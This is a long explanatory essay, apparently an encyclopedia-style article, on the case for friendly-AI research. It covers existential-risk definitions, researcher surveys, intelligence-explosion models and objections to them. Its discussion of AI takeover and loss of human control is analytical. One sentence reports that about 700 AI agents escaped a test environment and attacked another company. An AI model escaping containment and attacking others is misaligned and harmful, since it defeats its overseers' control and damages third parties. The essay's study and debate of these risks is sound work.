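# Accelerating AI as an existential threat: the case for funding friendly-AI research and the objections to it

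## The claim, its terms and the people who first made it

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of programmers, philosophers and physicists argued that artificial intelligence could end human civilisation. They feared a machine smarter than its makers, with slightly wrong goals, that people could no longer switch off. They wanted funding for research on how to make such machines safe before anyone knew how to build one. Critics answered that intelligence is not the same as power, that machines lack the drives that animals evolved, or that people should worry about armies and companies instead.

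### Three terms

"Existential" has a fairly strict meaning here. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, graded dangers by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each one) and probability. An existential risk affects everyone, and its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A superintelligent machine that wiped out humanity would qualify, but a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom did not count even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential.

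The book *Calamity Theory* criticizes this literature. Its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that Bostrom set the threshold for existential danger far too high and demoted planetary-scale violence to a lesser class. Bostrom had said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and his definition sorts dangers without measuring the suffering they cause. The objection still has some force when money is at stake, because a donor who funds only work on existential dangers will pass over the others.

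Whether a danger counts as existential depends mostly on whether the harm would be permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance of two more of the eight largest democracies sliding into authoritarian rule by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would fall short of an existential catastrophe as long as their citizens could later win back their freedom. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would qualify, even if no one died. Bostrom's wording is also odd, because a machine that replaced humanity might itself count as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Later writers mostly speak of humanity instead, and "existential threat" below means a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its future prospects.

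A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be one program that outdid the leading virologists, generals, programmers and negotiators at their own work. A chess engine that beats every living player falls far short of this definition. The unreleased model whose 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, comes closer, but even excellent work of that kind in one field does not meet the "nearly all" requirement. Some researchers think superintelligence is no longer hypothetical. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers that month, 5.9% said that it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

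Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, coined the term "friendly AI" for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way even as the machine rewrites its own code. If asked to solve a hard mathematical problem, a friendly AI would do what it could with the computers at hand, leave everyone unharmed, and behave the same way after its thousandth revision. Friendliness is not the same as alignment, the current name for making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. A superintelligence that faithfully obeys a general planning a war of conquest is not friendly, although it is aligned in one sense because it does what its operator intends.

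### The argument in five steps

Put together from several of these writers, the early argument runs as follows.

1. AI progress is accelerating.
2. That progress can carry AI systems past the human level.
3. A system more capable than people need not share their goals.
4. Once such a system is running, people may be unable to correct it.
5. Therefore governments, companies and donors should fund research on friendly AI beforehand.

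Bostrom's own example shows how (3) and (4) are supposed to work. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, but they have mistakenly built it to treat a subgoal, more computing, as its supreme goal. Without any malice, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked the question in the process. Bostrom stated that this outcome follows only if the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to bring it about. Much of the later dispute is about that condition.

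Premise (1) matters less to the argument than its place at the top suggests. If AI progress were steady, (2) to (4) could all still be true, and the danger would arrive later. Acceleration is the reason to fund the research now rather than in thirty years.

The argument is also incomplete, because it moves from premises about what "can" and "may" happen to a conclusion about what "should" be done. It needs two further premises, that a modest chance of losing everything justifies the expense and that research done in advance would help. Bostrom offered some support for the first. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because people can act only on the knowledge they have. He also explained why the work has to come early. People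 learned to live with fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from an error that ended the species. (5) is most open to objection because none of this shows that research on a machine that does not yet exist would be useful.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Those who think that progress is slowing, or that the usual measures of it mislead, deny (1). Others deny (2) because they see intelligence as a bundle of separate skills, so that "past the human level" names no definite point. Others reply that the fear projects animal drives onto machines. They can accept that a machine's goals might differ from ours and still deny that the difference is dangerous, since a machine with no urge to survive or dominate has no reason to resist correction. This reply is harder to place, but it challenges the step from (3) to (4). The objection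 that intelligence is not power applies only to (4), since people could still correct a very clever system that had no hands or money and could be switched off.

The other objections concern what to do. Some critics hold that research on friendly AI comes too early to be useful, which directly contradicts (5). According to the race argument, caution by one developer or state fails because a rival will press on, so even successful research might go unused. The military-fear objection is that we should fear people and states using AI as a weapon; someone who holds this view can accept every premise up to (4) and still want the money spent on restraining armies. Some critics also suspect that the people issuing the warnings have something to sell. This suspicion doesn't contradict any of the premises, but it affects how far to trust those people on (2) and (4), for which evidence was thin for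 a long time.

### From Joy's essay to the open letter

The public history of the claim starts in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. The idea that machines might surpass people was already old. The statistician I. J. Good had set it out in 1965 and Vernor Vinge in 1993, and Joy got it from Ray Kurzweil. But here a leading figure of the computer industry treated it as a reason for alarm. Joy feared intelligent robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves. He proposed giving up the dangerous lines of research, which differs from (5), where the assumption is that someone will build the machines regardless.

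In the same year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence built without special care would probably be a disaster, and friendliness became the institute's subject. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

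AI did not yet dominate the subject. When Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability, he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. He added that he meant the order as a basis for discussion.

The idea reached a mass audience in 2014. In May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published an article in the *Independent*, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They said the effects would depend in the short term on who controlled the technology, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all.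 They complained that hardly anybody outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying the question seriously. Because three of the four writers were physicists, it was easy to dismiss the article as the opinion of outsiders. That summer Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the argument more fully than any earlier work.

That became harder in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark had co-founded, released an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk got the most press attention, but Russell also signed, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI. Thousands more people signed later.

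The letter is mild. The signatories observed that AI research was "progressing steadily", which is not (1). They wrote that AI could bring huge benefits, possibly even an end to disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Questions about the long-term control of very capable systems appear only in an attached list of research priorities, next to items on law, employment and software verification. Signing the letter therefore meant endorsing something like (5), in a form that hardly anyone would oppose, and we can infer little from it about what a signatory thought of (2), (3) or (4). LeCun, for example, later became a prominent critic of the extinction scenario.

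### How many AI researchers share the worry

AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI venues since 2016. Its newest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from answers given in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked them for the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction, or a comparably lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Of the 1,489 answers pooled from three wordings of the question, 51% were 10% or higher and 26% were 25% or higher.

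In the previous round, in October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. In one version of its question, it asked for the probability that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

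The median doubled in fourteen months, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People who answer such questions like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few of them change their answers. The mean rose by only about two points.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics complained that the framing of the 2023 question promoted the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts replies, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, that it assigned the three wordings at random, that each produced a median of 5% or 10%, and that every respondent also got a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. That answers the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the results, but it does not show that the respondents are good at forecasting, and there is evidence in the survey that they are not. The 2024 respondents put even odds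 on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. This inconsistency is a good reason to treat the same people's extinction estimates as rough.

Who is asked matters even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, admits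 that they are not representative. AI Impacts' sample is far better than either, though only a tenth of those invited replied, and the group thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading companies.

A survey from University College London seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam reports that her team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their views and concluded that they are not concerned. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in reply to an open question. The two findings are compatible, since one team asked how likely extinction is and the other asked what comes first to mind. Still, one might expect someone who really believed in a one-in-ten chance of extinction to mention it. Perhaps many respondents are unsure of their own estimates, or see the danger as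 too remote to do anything about.

AI Impacts' data weakly suggest the same thing. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents rated the spread of false information by AI a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Their estimates of the risk of human extinction also varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that the quartiles lie at 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which is high for a risk of extinction, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. They split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The conclusion that AI safety research deserves more support has won wider agreement than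 any other part of the early argument.

The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with humanity's future. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The warnings followed an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out sequences of actions, got out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

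## What "accelerating" means, and whether AI progress accelerates

Writers have defended premise (1), that AI progress is accelerating, with three different claims. These concern the price of computing, machines that improve machines, and the limits of forecasting. They are easy to confuse because writers use the terms "acceleration" and "singularity" for all three.

### Three claims under one name

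In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended a trend in the amount of computation a dollar buys, which had grown exponentially for decades. He thought the percentage growth rate was also rising slowly, though his claim of steady exponential growth is better known. He predicted that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress, and he dated the singularity to 2045, as Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

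In 1965, I. J. Good described a feedback loop in machine design. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument does not depend on computing getting cheaper. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky restated it as a question about returns on investment. The question is how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether the next round brings a larger or smaller gain.

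Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that we could no longer predict the future once minds smarter than ours exist, because we would have to be as clever as they are to foresee what they will do. He called that point the singularity and expected Good's loop to bring it about. Burden traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s.

None of these claims implies the others. Computing can get cheaper at a steady rate because engineers and investors keep working on it, without any machine improving itself. A steady exponential is also one of the easiest curves to forecast, which is how Kurzweil could name a year. Good's loop could be real but weak, with each improvement leading to a smaller one until progress stops. Vinge's point could arrive without either, if human programmers happened to build a machine that was smarter than they were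 but no good at AI research.

People still conflate the claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses "the singularity" for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, which applies Vinge's term to Good's idea. People also use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. In a note for the research organisation METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill complain that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and some only for research without humans. Here it means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, whether or not progress speeds up as a result.

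### How strong the loop has to be

A simple equation makes Good's claim precise:

dI/dt = k·I^r

I is the capability of AI systems, t is time in years, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent r measures how much capability helps in producing more capability. If I doubles, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2^r. For r = 1 the solution is I = e^(kt), ordinary exponential growth. For any other r, starting from I = 1, it is I^(1−r) = 1 + (1−r)kt. With k = 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values:

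| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The last column follows from how long each doubling takes. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes fourteen months, the second ten and the third seven. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. With r = 1, every doubling takes nearly seventeen months. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

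Even the slowest curve accelerates in the everyday sense. With r = 0.5, capability rises by 0.56 in the first year and 0.94 in the fourth, but its percentage growth falls from 56% to 31%. AI could therefore improve by more every year without heading for an explosion, which requires the percentage itself to rise. After one year the three curves stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78. Any real measure of AI capability has errors larger than these differences, so we cannot tell from a short record which curve we are on. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is mostly about whether r is above 1 and how long it would stay there.

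The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows where r might come from, using a standard economic model of research in which AI systems do all the work. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so the research workforce doubles. But researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so the workforce's output grows only as its size to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which lowers the exponent by β. The result is r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive only if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and the loop weakens, even though machines do all the research.

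Good was wrong to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Such a machine might design a better one and then find the next improvement harder to make.

Ord adds that this model describes a growing workforce of equally clever machines. Machines that also became cleverer could progress faster.

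Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and he treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must fail before year four. Capability might follow the steep curve across a very wide range and then flatten out. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date. For example, if the rate of progress is I·log(I), capability grows as a double exponential.

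His most useful addition is the *generation time*, the time each round of the loop takes. If experiments and training runs make every round take at least three months, at most sixteen rounds fit into four years, and sixteen finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds keep shrinking towards zero. A minimum generation time therefore makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but sixteen large improvements in four years would still overwhelm most institutions.

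### Objections to an explosion

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that faster hardware does not make a machine intelligent without matching progress in software, and that this progress required a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They also argued that the further scientists go into a system as intricate as the brain, the more specialised knowledge each further step requires, which they called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must fit into the genome, which holds only tens of millions of bytes after compression, so the brain must contain a great deal of repetition.

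Much of that exchange is now out of date, because engineers built today's AI systems by training large networks on data, without first working out how people think. But the record does not rule out a brake on AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also each grown about threefold a year. Steady progress from rapidly growing effort is what one would expect if the problems were getting harder.

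In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if ideas get harder to find in field after field, it would be strange for AI to be exempt. He relies partly on economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The reply is that the equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, and they prevent an explosion only if they outweigh λ. In Thorstad's own example, research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly twenty times, so each doubling of effort came with nearly five doublings of density. If better chips had also supplied the researchers, that return would have been far more than a feedback loop needs. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, and the historical rise in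 research effort is weaker evidence against one than it first appears.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Chip designers need factories, and AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work rather than the final training of its products. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might achieve little more than a thousand would. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system whose running cost comes from two necessary processes, of which AI improves only one. If the two start out costing the same, eliminating the cost of one only halves the total. They expect such mismatches to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls when it reaches something AI cannot yet improve.

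François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different objection in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that intelligence works only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture. A person who grew up without other people would achieve little, however good their brain. Most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so its surroundings would soon limit what a cleverer brain could do on its own. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet in his view still advances at a roughly linear pace, although the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

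That same year, Yudkowsky replied that people and chimpanzees live in the same world but achieve very different things in it because their brains differ. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet they also enabled people to build moon rockets. This is a good answer to the suggestion that surroundings matter more than brains. It doesn't answer Chollet's point about science, because it shows only that a better brain helps, not that the benefits compound.

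The way companies now use AI weakens Chollet's argument somewhat. An AI agent at a leading laboratory works with the company's code, tools and computers and alongside many copies of itself, so it has the surroundings that Chollet thought an isolated brain would lack. Those surroundings suit some tasks much better than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Computers can check code and mathematics quickly and cheaply, so both are well suited to a feedback loop. Progress in these two fields could explode while AI remained mediocre at messier work such as running a hospital.

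Other sceptics objected that AI improves mainly because engineers give it more data, which is unlikely to lead to self-improvement. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answer that a new kind of system could appear at any time, but this is a weak reply because the same could be said of almost anything. A better answer is that AI systems now write much of the code that trains their successors. Data remains a concern, though, and the researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, self-improvement depends on whether AI systems can produce good training data for other AI systems, which engineers are only starting to find out.

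### What the trends show

METR tests AI systems on tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months, including one in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

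METR has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The series therefore becomes unreliable at the horizons where an intelligence explosion would begin to show.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One number may not capture intelligence, but the index can show whether progress has changed pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by about fifteen points a year after April 2024, about 90%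 faster than before. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose by about sixteen points a year, so the pace has hardly changed since the speed-up.

The pace seems to have increased only once. If r were above 1, it would have kept increasing, but the index shows at most a slight further increase. The timing also counts against Good's loop as the cause. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved was still in the low single digits in January 2025. AI systems can therefore have contributed little to a speed-up that began the previous spring. More computing and new ways of training models to reason are likelier causes.

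Thorstad also complained that exponential growth in hardware produces only steady gains in performance, and Epoch's data fit this claim. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the data that the index rises about 6.5 points whenever training computation grows by a factor of e (roughly 2.7), or about fifteen points for every tenfold increase. Nobody has a good way to say what a point is worth, so it is unclear whether fifteen points is a modest gain.

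Premise (1) is therefore true in a modest sense, because AI progress was faster after 2024 than before it, but this speedup is not evidence of an explosion.

### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies provide more direct evidence about the loop. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose to over 80% by May 2026. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to produce these two figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, compares the research decisions of Claude models with those of the company's researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, while models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time.

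Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of its progress. This is more consistent with AI doing 26% of the work than it may seem. If AI did that share instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, the whole would take 74% of the former time, and research would run about 35% faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly without creating a new bottleneck.

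OpenAI's figures have risen even more steeply, but they mostly measure inputs to research. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the jump at the end came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who spend $600 a day on AI probably find it useful, but it may save them only an hour.

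METR ran a test that comes closer to measuring results. It used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Over 82 steps they had made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further percentage point took about sixteen hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been made, but an intelligence explosion would also have to continue beyond that stage.

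Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, try to say how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training computing stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return is taken to be 1. The figure of 6.5 is how many index points are gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computing does. The condition then holds if one extra index point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic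 would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the middle quantity comes from a staff survey and has almost no direct evidence behind it. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, compared with a gain of roughly zero in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored sixteen points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

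Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and technical workers in METR's survey put theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain comes to about 4% a point. People are also poor judges of their own gains, and in a METR study published in 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems went from nearly useless to central in the laboratories' work, so the latest points may be worth far more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not currently sustain itself but is getting stronger. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

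Two weeks after their paper, on 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a more alarming one, also titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They argue that only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems, so once a system matches the best of these people, one company could run the equivalent of millions of them. That workforce would help to build a better system, which would make the workforce more effective again. Stan reports that the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

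董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that they also cite historical estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they regard such a speed-up as far from certain. Shortages of computing, research tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it.

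The two September papers are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues ask about the loop as it is now, while Hinton's group asks about a future in which machines do all the research. But one paper's numbers affect the other's conclusion. If the return to research is 1.2 rather than 1, and both groups mean the same thing by it, an index point needs to raise research effort by only 13% for the loop to sustain itself. If the return is 1.9, 8% is enough, which is less than the 9% implied by Anthropic's engineers' answers. Economists often estimate such returns from poor proxies, such as counts of published papers, so the difference between 1 and 1.9 doesn't deserve much weight. The finding that the loop falls short today is therefore fairly fragile, since it depends on a return that nobody knows well and a productivity gain that most people think is exaggerated. These two errors may bias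 the result in opposite directions.

In August 2025 METR published a study in which experts and people with a strong forecasting record estimated the chance that the growth of effective computing, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts are closer than they look, because an AI system could build its own successor and still take as long as people do.

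## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can grow past the human level

Premise (2) is that AI progress can take AI systems past the human level, which assumes that there is a level to pass. Some critics consider this a conceptual error. They say the early writers treated intelligence as one substance, of which a mouse has a little, a person has more and a future machine could have almost any amount. The critics think of a mind as a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others. They add that no mind can know more about the world than observation and experiment can teach it.

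### Pinker's objection

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made this objection repeatedly, including in a June 2022 essay about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pinker wrote that only people who think of intelligence as an all-powerful elixir would care whether the best self-driving system would also make a good babysitter. He accepted that psychologists find a general factor in people's test results, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. But he compared it to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves.

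Aaronson was more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker by its blunders. They continued the argument that July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blogger sympathetic to Pinker traced his position to his research on regular and irregular verbs. That seems plausible. Pinker's theory is that English speakers form "walked" by applying a rule but retrieve "went" from memory, so what looks like one ability depends on two mechanisms. Someone who has spent years studying abilities this way will be suspicious of treating intelligence as a single thing.

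In 2023 Pinker discussed the subject by email with Hanania, who had just written an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that opponents of IQ research had caused the mistake by attacking the general factor with such bad arguments that other people came to see intelligence as something real, on a linear scale that extends across species to machines. This might explain why people believe in the scale, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

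In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker refused the psychiatrist and blogger's challenge to a public debate and gave his arguments in writing instead. Alexander quoted the argument about intelligence in an open letter replying to Pinker. Pinker describes any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", which can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He accuses his opponents of extrapolating from animals through dull and clever people to a superintelligence that knows everything.

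Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a longer list of such errors in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He thought that the fear of superintelligence rested on five assumptions:

- AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.
- Engineers will give AI systems a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
- They can reproduce human intelligence in silicon.
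- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly found no evidence for any of them. He held that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but people don't consider squirrels superhuman.

### What would defeat the early argument

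Pinker and Kelly combine four claims about intelligence: it has no single measure, it has an upper limit, it is not omniscience, and it is not power. All four may be true, but most of them only slightly weaken the early argument.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, asks of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?" Someone who fears superintelligence can answer that, even if intelligence has no single measure, the machine would be smarter at nearly everything, from virology to negotiation. Remaining better at a few tasks would not necessarily protect humans, just as squirrels' better memory for acorns has never stopped people from cutting down their woods.

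An upper limit would defeat premise (2) only if it lay close to the human level. Kelly was right that the early writers had no proof of unlimited growth, but they didn't need it. Limits also differ from task to task. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will play it better. In chess, the best human players were far below the limit, and computers kept improving for decades after surpassing them. Evolution probably did not bring people to the limit in engineering or persuasion, since a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about twenty watts.

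The claim about omniscience is the easiest to prove. *The Power of Intelligence* argues from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the system a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about twenty days. Quantum uncertainty also limits the precision of measurements, so some forecasts are impossible for any intelligence.

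But the early argument does not require a machine that knows everything. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader pointed out that people would ask a well-designed machine for plans that work despite unpredictable events, not for predictions of those events. A builder can make a sound roof without knowing when the next storm will come. Bostrom's imagined machine, which turns the solar system into a calculator, would need a great deal of engineering but not long-range weather forecasts. So Pinker's point counts against anyone who equates superintelligence with omniscience, but it does not refute (2) to (4).

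The last of the four claims concerns power. If machines could outdo people at nearly every cognitive task and still be unable to resist correction, premise (4) would be false, and most of the case for urgent research would fail. None of the other three claims would weaken the case more, though a low upper limit on intelligence would weaken it as much.

### Attempts to measure intelligence

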